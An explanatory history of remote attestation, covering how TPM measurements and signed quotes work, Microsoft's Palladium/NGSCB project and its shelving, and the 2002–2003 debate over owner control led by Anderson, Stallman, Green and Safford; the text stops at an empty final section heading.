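# Remote attestation and owner control, from Microsoft's Palladium to Web Environment Integrity and AI chips

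## What remote attestation proves, and to whom

Remote attestation lets a computer, phone or chip prove to a party elsewhere what software it runs or what state it is in. The device records a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it, and a security chip signs the record with a key that software alone cannot extract. Companies use it to keep infected laptops off their networks, and cloud customers use it to check the machines that hold their data.

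Remote attestation came to public notice in 2002 with Palladium, Microsoft's plan for a redesigned PC, and people have argued about it ever since. They object mainly to how the proof can be used, rather than to the cryptography, because a service can demand it from a device's owner and then use it against the owner's wishes. Critics made the same complaint about Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal for browsers in 2023, and it is now relevant to AI chips that would report on themselves to a manufacturer or a government.

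*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a January 2023 Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the attester as the device that produces the evidence, the verifier as the party that checks it, and the relying party as the one that acts on the result, for instance by admitting the device to a network. A bank that checks its customers' devices itself is both verifier and relying party. If the two are separate, the device may get a result from the verifier and present it to many services, like a passport, or each service may forward the evidence to the verifier, as an employer checks a reference. The document also defines an owner for the verifier and an owner for the relying party, each of whom sets policy, but no such role for the attester's owner, the person or organisation with legal control of the device.

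### From start-up to signed quote

On a PC, the security chip is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which holds keys, stores measurements and signs them. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of software, a number computed from the whole program. In practice, any change to the program changes the number.

Measuring begins at power-on, with code stored in memory that is hard or impossible to alter. This code hashes the bootloader (the small program that loads the operating system), sends the hash to the TPM, and only then starts the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel can do the same for an application. A malicious kernel cannot suppress its own measurement because the bootloader records it before the kernel runs.

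The TPM folds these measurements into a platform configuration register (PCR), which software cannot set freely. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the specification that an industry consortium maintains for the chip, defines the operation, which goes by the name "extend". The chip joins the new measurement to the register's old value, hashes the pair and stores the result:

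new value = H(old value || measurement)

Here H is the hash function and || means writing one number after the other. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces numbers of up to 78 digits, so this example uses a simpler one. Every value has two digits, and H divides the joined four-digit number by 97 and returns the remainder. The register starts at 00. The bootloader's measurement is 41, the kernel's is 27 and the application's is 58. Someone then alters the kernel, which changes its measurement to 90.

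| Step | Original kernel | Altered kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 00 | 00 |
| Extend with the bootloader | 0041 → 41 | 0041 → 41 |
| Extend with the kernel | 4127 → 53 | 4190 → 19 |
| Extend with the application | 5358 → 23 | 1958 → 18 |

Only the kernel differs, yet the final value is 18 instead of 23. Order also matters, since swapping the bootloader and kernel in the original measurements gives 36. Unlike a real hash, the toy version is easy to forge. If the altered kernel sent the TPM a made-up measurement of 63 in place of the application's 58, the register would still end at 23. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a number, and the whole scheme depends on that difficulty.

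To obtain a report, the verifier sends a fresh random number. The TPM signs that number together with a hash of the chosen registers, producing a quote. Because the number is new each time, the device cannot replay a quote from before the alteration. As the tutorial *TPM2 Quote* points out, the quote does not include the register values, so the device sends them separately, along with a log of the individual measurements. The verifier recomputes the register values from the log, checks that their hash matches the signed one, and compares the log entries with reference values, which are the measurements of software it accepts. It can also judge code by who signed it, so it doesn't need a list of every acceptable version.

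Remote attestation doesn't stop an altered kernel from running. Under the Trusted Computing Group's specification, a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately. A separate mechanism, Secure Boot, blocks unapproved software from starting.

### Keys, and the people who vouch for them

In October 2003 a reader commenting on *The EFF's report on trusted computing*, an article on the Linux news site LWN, asked how a server could tell which browser he used if he could send back any response he liked. With ordinary software the server cannot tell, but with attestation the response is signed with a key that the owner cannot extract without physically attacking the chip.

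Each TPM has a unique endorsement key. The chip's maker can issue a certificate vouching that the key is in a genuine TPM, and the computer's manufacturer can add a second certificate vouching that the chip is properly connected to that machine. Without a certificate from someone the verifier trusts, an endorsement key proves no more than a key anybody could generate in software.

If a machine signed everything with its unique endorsement key, services could pool their records to track it. The TPM therefore signs quotes with a separate attestation key, and the owner can have several. A third party, the attestation certificate authority, certifies that such a key belongs to a genuine TPM without identifying which one. The authority first encrypts a challenge that only the holder of the endorsement key can decrypt. The TPM releases the answer only if the attestation key is loaded on the same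 chip. Once the authority receives the right answer, it issues the certificate.

The restriction on attestation keys that matters most for the disputes that followed is that they may sign only data whose hash the TPM has computed itself. Reports generated inside the TPM begin with a fixed marker, and the chip will not let the key sign any outside message that begins with the same marker. As a result, neither the owner nor malware in full control of the operating system can have a forged quote signed.

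The registers also control access to secrets. Sealed storage encrypts data so that only the same device running the same measured software can decrypt it. In the toy example, a key sealed to the value 23 stays locked when the register holds 18. In October 2003 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, published Seth Schoen's critique *Trusted Computing*, which gives the example of a private diary. The SirCam worm had been mailing files from infected PCs to random strangers. If the diary were in sealed storage, the strangers could not decrypt it, and a tampered copy of the diary program could not open it either. But a software publisher can use the same mechanism to stop a rival's program from opening files that the owner created.

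### What a quote leaves unproven

A hash identifies software but doesn't show whether it is secure. A program full of holes still has a stable measurement, and a verifier that accepts the measurement accepts the holes. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) acknowledges that a software hash becomes meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit of the code. The measurement can also be out of date. If an attacker takes over a program through a bug an hour after start-up, the register still holds the measurement of the clean program.

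A quote also doesn't show that the hardware was built as specified. The Trusted Computing Group calls the components at the bottom of the chain roots of trust, and says that one has to trust them "because misbehavior is not detectable". That trust rests on certificates and expert evaluation rather than proof. Schoen worried that a manufacturer could add undocumented features, including a covert channel that leaks secrets through the attestation certificates, and that a buyer would have no way to find out. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025), users before that update could only assume that a TPM was working correctly, because they had no cryptographic way to check which firmware the chip itself ran. The update narrows the gap for firmware, but I don't think it answers Schoen's concern, which extended to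 the chip's hardware and its manufacturer.

The LWN reader had also spotted that he could get around the check by running one genuine machine with the approved browser and relaying everyone else's requests through it. The quote would be authentic, but it would describe the wrong computer. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require evidence to be securely bound to the environment it describes. A designer has to provide this binding in addition to the signature.

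### Whom the check protects

The protocol is the same no matter who asks for the quote, but four cases differ in whether the relying party and the owner want the same thing.

An owner can use attestation against malware. If a virus replaces part of the operating system, the owner's other machines, or a service acting for the owner, can detect the changed measurement and withhold private data until someone repairs the computer. Nobody in the 2003 debate objected much to this use, and Schoen called it obviously useful.

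An employer may use remote attestation to admit to its network only those laptops that run the software it has chosen. Employees may resent this, but the company owns the laptops, so the check enforces the owner's policy on a user. If the company demands the same proof from an employee's own phone, however, it is imposing its policy on the phone's owner.

A service may use remote attestation against the device's owner, whom the design then treats as one of the attackers to be stopped. This threat model is called "owner as adversary". For example, a film distributor wants to know that the player on a customer's PC will not make copies. Birkholz and colleagues include a newer example in their list of standard uses, in which a manufacturer sells a device containing a machine-learning model and wants to hide the model's details from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves". Schoen regarded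 this threat model as an exception in the history of computer security, and noted that the promoters of trusted computing left it out of their public case. He also granted that game companies could use it to detect cheats, and that research projects that borrow strangers' PCs for calculations could rely on the results.

In the last case a customer uses attestation against a cloud operator. The operator owns the machine, so this too treats an owner as a possible adversary, but the weaker party is now the one asking for proof, which reverses the usual sympathies. The Trusted Computing Group observes that customers are better protected when the chip vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies, since an attack would then need both to collude, but that operators increasingly make their own chips. It adds that if a state compels an operator to install a compromised build, the customer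 learns nothing useful from an unexplained hash.

### Five powers an owner may hold

An attestation design can leave the owner more or less control, and five powers make the differences visible:

1. Switching attestation off, so that the device attests to nobody.
2. Declining a request, so that a particular verifier gets no quote while others still can.
3. Misreporting, which means making the device attest to a state that it is not in.
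4. Installing one's own keys, so that approval of software or devices does not depend on the manufacturer's keys alone.
5. Inspecting what the device reports, and to whom.

Schoen confirms that the TPM design let an owner turn the chip off or refuse an individual request, but not obtain a false quote. He wanted to give owners that ability too, under a feature he called Owner Override.

Anyone authorised to create keys on a TPM can create an attestation key, and an organisation can act as the certifying authority for its own machines. This works well when the organisation is also the verifier, but a bank decides for itself whose certificates to accept, and it will not accept one that a customer has issued to herself. The measurement log and the register values, which the TPM does not treat as secret, can be inspected, but inspection does not expose the hidden channels that worried Schoen.

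Developers of trusted computing defended the design by saying that attestation is voluntary, since the owner can always decline. Schoen replied that the right to decline is worth little if owners who use it lose access to the service. He pointed to online banks that claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and to MSN, Microsoft's web portal, which briefly blocked competing browsers. In both cases, users got around the restriction by setting their browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. This would not have worked if the sites had been able to demand an attestation quote, because a customer with a different browser would have been refused whether they provided an accurate quote or declined to provide one.

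Misreporting therefore differs from switching attestation off or declining it, because a service can tell when an owner has refused and penalise her for it. If she can misreport what she is running, the service sees no refusal to penalise. This protects her choice of software but also makes the check useless to the game company.

How much pressure an owner faces depends on facts outside the protocol. A service that requires attestation loses every customer whose device cannot provide it, so the requirement drives away fewer customers as the hardware spreads. The pressure also depends on whether the customer can go elsewhere, which is easier with a news site than with an employer or a tax office. Schoen was forecasting both conditions, because in 2003 manufacturers had only begun to install the chips.

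## 1999 to 2005: Microsoft's Palladium and the plan for a trusted PC

The chips Schoen wrote about came from an industry effort that began in October 1999, a few months after a dispute over another identifier in PC hardware. Intel had launched the Pentium III, a processor with a unique serial number that software could read. Privacy groups warned that websites could use the number to recognise a computer wherever its user went online, and called for a boycott. Intel offered a way to switch the number off, and left it out of later processors.

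The same worry soon returned, because a security chip needs a unique key. *Microsoft Palladium*, by the American privacy group EPIC, compared the machine identifiers in Microsoft's new design to the Pentium serial number. Microsoft (2003) replied in a technical FAQ that any program could read the serial number, but that programs needed the user's consent to use the security chip's key.

Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) in 1999. They wrote the first specifications for the TPM, and the Trusted Computing Group took them over in April 2003. By that summer, three manufacturers were selling version 1.1 of the chip and IBM was putting it in PCs, but Windows had no built-in support for it. Microsoft was waiting for version 1.2, which it needed for a much larger project of its own.

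### From film protection to Palladium

Microsoft's project "was not born out of the TCPA work," Mario Juarez, one of its product managers, said in eWeek's *Microsofts Latest Security Plan*. According to *The Big Secret* (Levy, 2002), the Newsweek article that revealed Palladium in June 2002, it began in 1997 with Peter Biddle, who handled Microsoft's relations with the DVD industry and was looking for an answer to Hollywood's fear of digital copying. He and two researchers, Paul England and John Manferdelli, took time from their regular jobs to design protected vaults inside Windows. Intel rejected the idea at first but later changed its mind, AMD joined eagerly, and Microsoft made it an official project in October 2001.

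Manferdelli said in an interview that Microsoft (2002) published about a week after the Newsweek article that the team had started with online films and then realised the same design could protect many other kinds of data. Critics gave more weight to the design's origin in protecting films. EPIC pointed to two patents, granted to Microsoft in December 2001, on an operating system for digital rights management (DRM), software that enforces a publisher's rules for using a film, song or document. The patented system would refuse to load untrusted programs while protected content was in memory, and would have an identity that a content provider could check before sending anything. Palladium, as Microsoft later described it, kept the checkable identity but let untrusted programs run and isolated them from the protected data.

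Levy reported that Palladium would stop viruses, filter spam, and let people send e-mails that nobody could forward or write documents that expired after a week. A year later, Microsoft said in the FAQ that the technology would not stop viruses or spam by itself, and blamed "some hype in the media" for the impression that it would. But some of the hype came from Microsoft. Manferdelli had said in the 2002 interview that Palladium would "greatly reduce the risk of many viruses and spyware".

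In January 2003 Microsoft renamed Palladium the "next-generation secure computing base", or NGSCB, in a notice reproduced in Boing Boing's *Palladium changes name, but not stripes* (2003). Juarez said in Neowin's *What's in a name?* that the company had long intended a change, but conceded that misunderstandings around the old name had played a part. A small firm also had a claim to the name. Princeton CITP's *Microsoft De-Names Palladium* suggests that the name's bad associations were the more likely reason, though it considers many of them undeserved.

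### Two systems on one PC

*A Trusted Open Platform*, published in July 2003 by England, Lampson and colleagues, presents the engineers' case for the design. It points out that a mass-market operating system such as Windows has tens of millions of lines of code, including drivers from many companies, and that one mistake anywhere can expose all the data on the machine. Makers of game consoles and television set-top boxes avoid this problem by restricting what software can run. Microsoft wanted PCs to go on running anything, so it proposed making access to data depend on which program requested it.

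NGSCB divided the PC in two. Windows and its programs ran much as before, on what Microsoft called the left-hand side. On the right-hand side ran the nexus, a second and much smaller operating-system kernel, which hosted programs called nexus computing agents. *Next-Generation Secure Computing Base* (Cram, 2003), a Microsoft guide for developers, compares the two sides to a house and the fireproof safe inside it. Only the parts of a program that need protection belong in the safe. For example, a developer would leave most of a text editor in Windows and write a small agent only to sign finished documents.

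Windows could already be running when the nexus started. The hardware measured the nexus as it started, and the nexus then measured each agent that it loaded. Unlike a chain of measurements that begins at power-on, this one did not need to include the start-up firmware or Windows. A bank could therefore trust an agent on a PC even if its copy of Windows was full of viruses. Because the nexus could start after the operating system, it also did not control whether the machine started Windows, Linux or anything else.

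The nexus and the hardware beneath it gave agents four services. The first was isolated memory, which *Next-Generation Secure Computing Base*, an abstract for a talk by the Microsoft engineer LaMacchia, calls curtained memory. Each agent had an area of memory that no other program, not even the Windows kernel, could read or change. The hardware also had to stop disk controllers and other devices from writing there directly, since they can normally reach memory without going through the processor. To stay small, the nexus left jobs such as scheduling to Windows, and it encrypted any data before passing it to Windows. An infected copy of Windows might still have kept an agent from running, but it could not have read the agent's data.

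Secure input and output protected the path between the agent and the user. The keyboard encrypted each keystroke and the protected side of the system decrypted it, so a hidden program in Windows could not record a password. The agent displayed its output in windows that other programs could not capture. This required new keyboards and changes to the graphics hardware.

NGSCB's sealed storage could tie a secret to a single agent instead of to everything that had run since start-up. The program that sealed a secret specified the measurement of the program allowed to open it. Opening the secret also revealed which program had sealed it, so an agent could detect a false key planted by an attacker. A new version of the nexus would have been locked out of the old version's data, so England and colleagues suggested that the old version reseal its secrets to the new one, for example after checking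 a signed statement from the publisher.

Attestation was the fourth service. The agent supplied data, and the system attached the agent's measurement and signed the two together with a private key. In an interview that Microsoft (2003) published in May, the Windows architect Bryan Willman compared attestation to a notary confirming who signed a document without judging whether it is any good.

The system was meant to protect software from other software. Microsoft said in the FAQ that NGSCB would not defend against hardware attacks by "someone in control of the local machine", and England and colleagues explained that tamper resistance costs money while most attacks on users come through software. Microsoft noted that extracting the key from one chip would compromise only that PC. The lack of hardware protection still matters more to a film company than to a bank, because a film copied from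 one PC can spread to all the others. Four of the project's engineers, Biddle, England, Willman and Marcus Peinado, had argued in a 2002 paper that copy protection would fail for largely the same reason.

### How a server would decide whom to trust

Cram gives the example of a financial company that supplies NGSCB computers to its wealthiest customers. Put together with the operations that England and colleagues describe, a request for a customer's account records would go roughly as follows:

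1. The customer opens the company's program in Windows. The program asks the nexus to start the company's agent, and the nexus loads the agent into curtained memory and measures it.
2. The server sends a fresh random number.
3. The agent creates a temporary encryption key and asks for an attestation covering the random number and the public half of that key. The system adds the agent's measurement and signs the result.
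4. The server checks the signature and the certificates behind it, then compares the measurement with the one it recorded when the company approved the agent.
5. If everything matches, the server encrypts the records with the temporary key and sends them. Only the running agent can decrypt them.
6. To keep a copy, the agent encrypts the records on disk and seals the disk key to its own measurement.

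If a virus then alters the agent's program file, the agent's measurement will be different the next time it runs, so the server will reject it at step 4 and the sealed key will stay locked. This makes both the customer and the company safer. Microsoft let each company choose which programs its server would accept.

A film distributor could follow the same six steps with a video player as the agent and a film in place of the records. If the customer alters the player to save a copy or add subtitles, her version also has a new measurement, and the server rejects it as it would the infected one. The system cannot distinguish changes the owner wants from changes she doesn't, and whoever runs the server decides which versions to accept.

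### What Microsoft promised owners

Before Microsoft published the FAQ, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson and the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman had accused the industry of building PCs that would obey other people instead of their owners. Many of the FAQ's answers address that accusation.

Microsoft promised that "machine owners are in complete control of their machines and the programs they run". NGSCB would not block any ordinary program, and existing music players and other operating systems would still work. Anyone could write an agent without asking Microsoft. They could also write a different nexus, although Microsoft held patents on the design and had not yet announced licence terms. The user would decide which nexuses could run and which security functions each could use. Microsoft also promised to publish the source code of the nexus and its supporting software,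 and said it would never voluntarily build in a back door for governments.

Microsoft said in the FAQ that "NGSCB is not DRM", which was accurate in that NGSCB contained no rules about films or songs and could not search for illegal copies. But in the same answer Microsoft agreed that publishers could build DRM on top of it, and defined DRM systems as those that enforce rules a user has accepted even if the machine's owner later tries to get round them. Microsoft argued that the same mechanism could protect medical records held on somebody else's computer, or a company's confidential papers. That is a fair argument that the mechanism is useful, but it confirms the critics' point about how it works.

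Some critics claimed that Microsoft or others would be able to find and delete unlicensed programs on people's PCs. Microsoft denied this, said that NGSCB had no feature for deleting or disabling files, and declared itself "firmly opposed" to giving PCs any policing function. The published design supports the denial. Microsoft did acknowledge that an individual program could require a signed licence before running and enforce that requirement itself.

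Palladium's privacy arrangements were more elaborate than the Pentium III's. The user would have to authorise any software that revealed the chip's public key, and the chip would allow this only once each time the PC was switched on. For everyday use, the nexus would generate random keys and an outside company would certify them, much as the attestation certificate authority does for a TPM. Microsoft acknowledged that this company would be technically able to record which keys belonged to which machine. Users could also certify their own keys, but only for parties willing to trust them.

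So an owner would have held most of the five powers in some form. She could leave NGSCB off, or use sealed storage without attestation. England and colleagues add that she could choose which parties received attestations. She could install her own nexus or certify her own keys, though banks and film companies could refuse to accept either. The published source code would let experts inspect the software. The missing power was misreporting, which Schoen's Owner Override would have supplied.

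The FAQ also uses "user" and "owner" interchangeably, but in an office they are usually different people, and Microsoft expected businesses to be its first customers. A year earlier, Levy had remarked that some employees might resent a system that could log their e-mail and web browsing so thoroughly.

### Shelved, then "alive and kicking"

In May 2003 Microsoft first showed NGSCB in public, at its conference for hardware makers. Much of the hardware did not exist yet, so software simulated it. Shortly before the demonstration, security experts and possible customers said in eWeek's *Microsoft to Get More Control of the PC?* that the design might be more useful to Microsoft and its partners than to users. In October Microsoft gave developers a first version of the code to experiment with.

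At the next year's conference, in May 2004, CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* reported that Microsoft executives had confirmed the end of the project. Juarez told the magazine that customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their applications. He also said that Microsoft had gone public in 2002 with something "very, very far off in the future", and that chip makers had since improved security faster than it had expected. Newer processors, for instance, had a feature called NX that could mark areas of memory as data only, which blocks a common way of slipping malicious code into a program. Windows could use NX without waiting for the nexus.

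Microsoft denied the story the next day. "NGSCB is alive and kicking," Juarez said in eWeek's *Microsoft: Palladium Is Still Alive and Kicking* (2004), adding that a first version was still due in Longhorn, the next release of Windows. But he confirmed that the team was reworking the design so that existing applications could benefit without changes. In *Microsoft: Full Steam Ahead for Palladium* (Naraine, 2004), Juarez described a large British bank that was worried about having to change its applications, and an American manufacturer that liked stronger authentication for remote employees and business partners but wanted it to work out of the box.

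The two accounts are more alike than their headlines. Both report that Microsoft was abandoning the existing programming model and promising details of a new one later. In an analyst's report from the end of that month, *NGSCB: Back to the Drawing Board*, Cherry (2004) called the change a major revision of a technology that Microsoft had never fully developed. He advised customers to leave NGSCB out of their plans until proper documentation appeared.

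In 2005 Microsoft cut the plan back again. Longhorn became Windows Vista, and the main part of NGSCB it included was BitLocker, which encrypts the disk. On a PC with a suitable TPM, BitLocker can seal the disk key to measurements of the start-up software, so that a thief who alters that software or moves the disk to another computer cannot read the disk. The nexus, the agents and the encrypted keyboards never shipped. BitLocker needed only sealed storage, and no outside party had to demand or accept proof from the machine.

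### Why Microsoft retreated

The best-supported reason is developers' reluctance. Juarez gave it to the magazine that reported the cancellation and to the two outlets that carried his denial. As a company spokesman, he might have preferred it to a more embarrassing reason, but Cram's guide, written seven months earlier to encourage developers, describes the same burden. It calls the protected side "a very restricted development environment" and tells most programmers to split their applications in two. Agents could not share memory, had to describe their windows in a special format, and did not work with Microsoft's standard debugging tool.

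A developer who accepted all this would have had few users at first, because NGSCB required a new security chip and changes to the processor, chipset, graphics hardware and keyboard. Will Poole, a Microsoft vice president, told Levy that the company would have to ship 100 million units "before it really makes a difference". Until then, software companies had little reason to write agents, which left customers with little reason to pay for the hardware.

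Microsoft was also under schedule pressure. In 2002 Levy gave a rough date of 2004 for the next major Windows. Redmond Channel Partner's *Palladium Dont Fear the Nexus* (2003) gave 2005, and by May 2004 the expected date was 2006 or later. That August, Channel Insider's *Allchin Defends Longhorn Decision to Microsoft Employees* (2004) reported that Microsoft had removed a new file system from Longhorn to keep the date from slipping further. Nobody had campaigned against the file system, so Microsoft was clearly willing to drop big features just to save time. Schedule pressure therefore fits the 2005 cut, which press reports at the time linked to the deadline, better than the 2004 redesign, which Microsoft announced while still promising a first version in Longhorn.

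The evidence that public hostility killed the project is weaker. Juarez admitted that Microsoft renamed Palladium partly because of the controversy, which probably also explains much of the FAQ. In Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves security project NGSCB*, the analyst Roger Kay said that Microsoft had seen the technology as its "ticket to Hollywood", which was close to what the critics believed. But neither Kay nor Juarez said that the protests had changed the plan, and the customers Juarez described complained about the work involved rather than the loss of control. Hostility may have made some buyers and software companies more cautious, but the reports from 2004 do not show that it did.

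Attestation survived Microsoft's retreat because it was a function of the TPM as well as the nexus. A spokeswoman for the Trusted Computing Group told Tom's Hardware that Microsoft would keep its board seat and that the group's work would not be affected.

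## 2002 to 2003: the charge of "treacherous computing" and the replies

Ross Anderson began criticizing trusted computing a few days before Newsweek revealed Palladium, starting with the TPM. On 20 June 2002 he presented a paper on the TPM at a conference in Toulouse, and the New York Times ran a story the same day. According to *Fears of Misuse of Encryption System Are Voiced* (Markoff, 2002), Anderson called the alliance's standard a smoke screen by established companies that wanted to protect their markets.

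On 26 June 2002, Anderson posted the first version of *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2002), which he was still revising in August 2003. Richard Stallman's essay on the subject popularised the name "treacherous computing". In his August 2002 newsletter, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2002) remarked that people had written more about Palladium than about anything else in computer security in a very long time.

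### Anderson on control and censorship

Anderson nicknamed the TPM the "Fritz chip", after Senator Fritz Hollings, whose failed bill would have made such hardware compulsory in consumer electronics. In the revised version, *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003), he mainly argued that control of a PC would pass from its owner to whoever wrote its software.

Attestation reveals whether a program has been altered, and sealed storage keeps rival programs from reading its data, so the publisher would be able to enforce its rules even against the computer's owner. Anderson expected programs to fetch those rules from a server, so the publisher could also change them after the sale. For example, Disney could release a film only to players that charged a dollar per viewing.

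He thought censorship would follow. Media players would already download blacklists of pirated songs, and any file can be put on a blacklist. The police would get the first court order, against something few people would defend, such as a pornographic picture of a child. Litigants in libel and copyright cases would then ask for the same treatment. Eventually a dictator's secret police could delete everything a dissident had written on the system, wherever the copies were.

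Anderson also warned of a single point of control. He compared it to making everyone use the same bank or the same lawyer, and at a symposium in Berlin he imagined an American president with a button that turned off all the PCs in China. The attestation protocol lets each relying party set its own policy, so it does not create such a button. The danger would come from one company's software running almost everywhere, as Microsoft's did.

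He agreed that an owner could switch the chip off, but said she would then lose the keys to her protected files and perhaps access to her bank account. He compared the pressure to leave it on with the pressure to use Microsoft Word, which many people felt because their colleagues sent them Word documents. He suggested that by 2008 the consequences of switching the chip off might be intolerable.

### The economics of lock-in

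Critics and Microsoft agreed that the design had more valuable uses than protecting films. Bill Gates had told Newsweek that the company started with music and then realised that "e-mail and documents were far more interesting domains". Anderson attributed this interest in e-mail and documents to switching costs, the total cost to a customer of moving to a competitor's product.

In 2003, a law firm moving from Microsoft Office to OpenOffice, a free rival, had to install the new software, train its staff and convert its files. If this cost £50,000 (an invented figure) and the two products were equally good, Microsoft could charge the firm a total of up to £50,000, in present value, before leaving became cheaper than staying.

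Now suppose a thousand clients have sent the firm protected documents. The firm needs signed permission from each client to open them in OpenOffice. If each permission takes £100 of staff time, switching costs rise by £100,000 and the most Microsoft can charge rises from £50,000 to £150,000, although Office has not improved. Some clients will also refuse or fail to answer, and the firm cannot do without their files.

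Anderson took a rule from economists who study software: a software company is worth roughly the total cost of all its customers switching to competitors. He warned that the theory has "ifs and buts", such as the assumptions that the rival product is about as good and that the seller can charge customers nearly as much as they would bear. Even so, it explains why a company that already dominates its market would want stronger file protection. The clients in the example want only confidentiality, so lock-in can grow without any of them intending it.

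Competitors usually get around a closed file format by reverse engineering it, which means working it out from examples. Anderson pointed out that the law often gives them a right to try, but that encryption would make them fail. Lucky Green, an activist for public access to cryptography, described a further, legal obstacle in *Two additional TCPA/Palladium plays* (Green, 2002), an e-mail he sent on the day Anderson posted his FAQ. American copyright law banned tools that break copy protection, so a programmer who made OpenOffice read protected Word files could go to jail. Green cited Dmitry Sklyarov, whom the American authorities had arrested the year before over a program that processed protected documents.

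Companies were already using hardware to tie products together. Anderson described printers that rejected other firms' ink cartridges and phones that checked whether a battery was genuine. Each manufacturer had to pay for its own authentication chips, which was too expensive for most software companies. If every PC contained a suitable chip, any software company could tie its products together at little cost.

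### Stallman's essay and Green's revocable documents

Stallman, in *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, was concerned more with who controls a computer than with prices. He objected that the machine would hold keys its owner could not see, and that publishers would use those keys to decide which programs she could run and which documents she could read. In one of his examples, a boss e-mails an employee a risky order. When the plan goes wrong a month later, the e-mail has expired and the employee cannot prove that the decision was not his. In another, an employee sends a reporter evidence of wrongdoing, and the reporter's computer cannot open it.

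Stallman did not think buyers could protect themselves by studying the terms before accepting them, because a publisher could change the terms through an automatic update once people depended on its program. He also thought individuals would give in one at a time if the latest Word files opened only on a trusted PC, so he asked readers to organise and refuse collectively.

Green worked out how a publisher might cancel documents already on other people's machines:

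1. A document that expires needs a clock that the PC's owner cannot set back. PCs had no such clock, so the software would have to get the time from a server on the internet.
2. While the PC was connected, the publisher could send it licensing information, including a blacklist of pirated copies of its program.
3. The publisher could then block the pirated program and also every document ever made with it, on any computer.
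4. A court could order the same for a banned text. To identify the document, the publisher would need only a sample copy, the serial number of the program that created it, or the public key of the program's licensee.

People soon called this a document revocation list, and argued about it for much of August on a cryptography mailing list. The claim's most persistent critic used the name AARG!Anonymous. In *USENIX Security TCPA/Palladium Panel Wednesday* (AARG!Anonymous, 2002), he objected to the slides of a talk Green had just given at the hacker conference DEF CON. He said the published specification contained no secure clock, list of approved hardware or list of revoked serial numbers. Adam Back (2002), a cryptographer, replied in the same thread that leaving a feature out of current plans does not prevent it from being deployed later.

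They also disagreed about how much the hardware would matter. Ashwood (2002), in *Seth on TCPA at Defcon/Usenix*, argued that a revocation list would be worthless without trusted hardware to stop altered programs from running, because users could alter the program, extract its key and decrypt the document. AARG!Anonymous (2002) replied in the same thread that a list enforced by software alone would already work on most ordinary users, since he guessed that over 95 per cent of them would never alter their software. He added that the few who could break the hardware would release unprotected copies for everyone else. He thought a company might want such a list for its own papers, but he did not think a worldwide list would follow.

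His argument about what the chip would add is persuasive, but it does little to reassure owners because it implies that publishers could revoke documents without any chip. Gilmore (2002), a founder of the EFF, observed that Windows XP and Office XP already locked users out of their own data until they registered with Microsoft.

Green responded to the complaint that critics were speculating by describing specific methods. Peter Biddle of Microsoft had said that the company knew of no way to enforce software licences with Palladium and did not intend to use it for that. Green wrote down several ways overnight, and his patent agent filed an application for them the next day. This did not prove anything about Microsoft's plans, but it showed that the company's ignorance of a method was a poor reason to feel reassured.

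### Safford's reply

In October 2002, David Safford of IBM's research division answered the critics in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002), speaking for himself rather than for IBM. He defended only the TPM chip and its specification. He thought DRM was stupid, and said that it and Palladium would "have to defend themselves".

**The chip does not control execution.** Anderson had written that at start-up "Fritz takes charge", executing the first code and then checking and loading the operating system. Safford replied that the TPM only receives requests and returns answers. A later lecture by the German computer scientist Norbert Pohlmann lists the idea that the chip controls execution among common misconceptions. By August 2003 Anderson was calling the chip a "passive monitoring component". He presented this as a change between versions of the design, but Safford had tested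 an early chip, so Anderson's first description was probably wrong.

Anderson's practical point still held after the correction. A chip that withholds a key after the wrong software starts cannot stop that software from running, but it can keep the owner from using it to read her protected files.

**The specification contained no lists of approved or revoked software.** Anderson's first version did not mention such lists, but a later version in 2002 stated that the chip checked hardware against an approved list and software against a list of revoked serial numbers. Safford called this "pure speculation presented as fact". AARG!Anonymous made the same complaint in *Re: responding to claims about TCPA* (2002), but accepted that the chip could make such lists more secure. In 2003 Anderson said that Microsoft's nexus, rather than the chip, did the checking. That claim fits poorly with Microsoft's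 promise that anyone could write an agent without permission.

Attestation still needs lists of a kind, since a verifier's reference values amount to an approved list on its own server. In a message in the same thread, AARG!Anonymous reproduced the alliance's account from July 2002, in which owners run whatever they want, the chip reports it reliably, and the parties to a transaction decide whether to trust each other. The critics were wrong to claim that one central list would sit inside the PC, but the lists' location may not matter to an owner whose bank and employer reject her software.

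Safford said that IBM had never recorded the endorsement keys that would let it vouch for its chips, because no customer had asked, and that no central authority existed to certify the keys. Owners could disable access to the key or unplug the chip, which IBM mounted on a removable board. IBM's machines therefore could not yet provide strangers with the kind of attestation that the critics feared. This reflected IBM's business practice in 2002, though, and a manufacturer could change it by issuing certificates, which the specification already allowed.

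Safford said the designers wanted the chip to protect users' data from outside attack, and had not built it to withstand an owner who measured its power use or timing to work out its keys. He took this as evidence that the chip was not meant for DRM, because a film company cannot trust the computer's owner.

Anderson had written that an attacker could read data on the wires between the processor and the chip. Safford answered that private keys never leave the chip unencrypted. Both claims were correct, but they concerned different data. As AARG!Anonymous noted, the TPM handed an unsealed key to the application, which did the bulk of the decryption, so someone watching the wires might catch that key without obtaining the chip's private keys.

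Safford's account of the chip's purpose is less well supported. He wrote that the terms "DRM" and "copy protection" appeared nowhere on the alliance's website. But Gilmore had kept an early draft of the specification, since removed from the site, that named the delivery of films and songs as a possible use. Anderson (2002), in *Ross's TCPA paper*, said that Intel had told him it needed DRM to put the PC at the centre of home entertainment. AARG!Anonymous cited slides in which an Intel engineer said the five founding companies had very different ideas about what to include, which may explain why the accounts differ.

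### Why attestation against an owner needs tamper resistance

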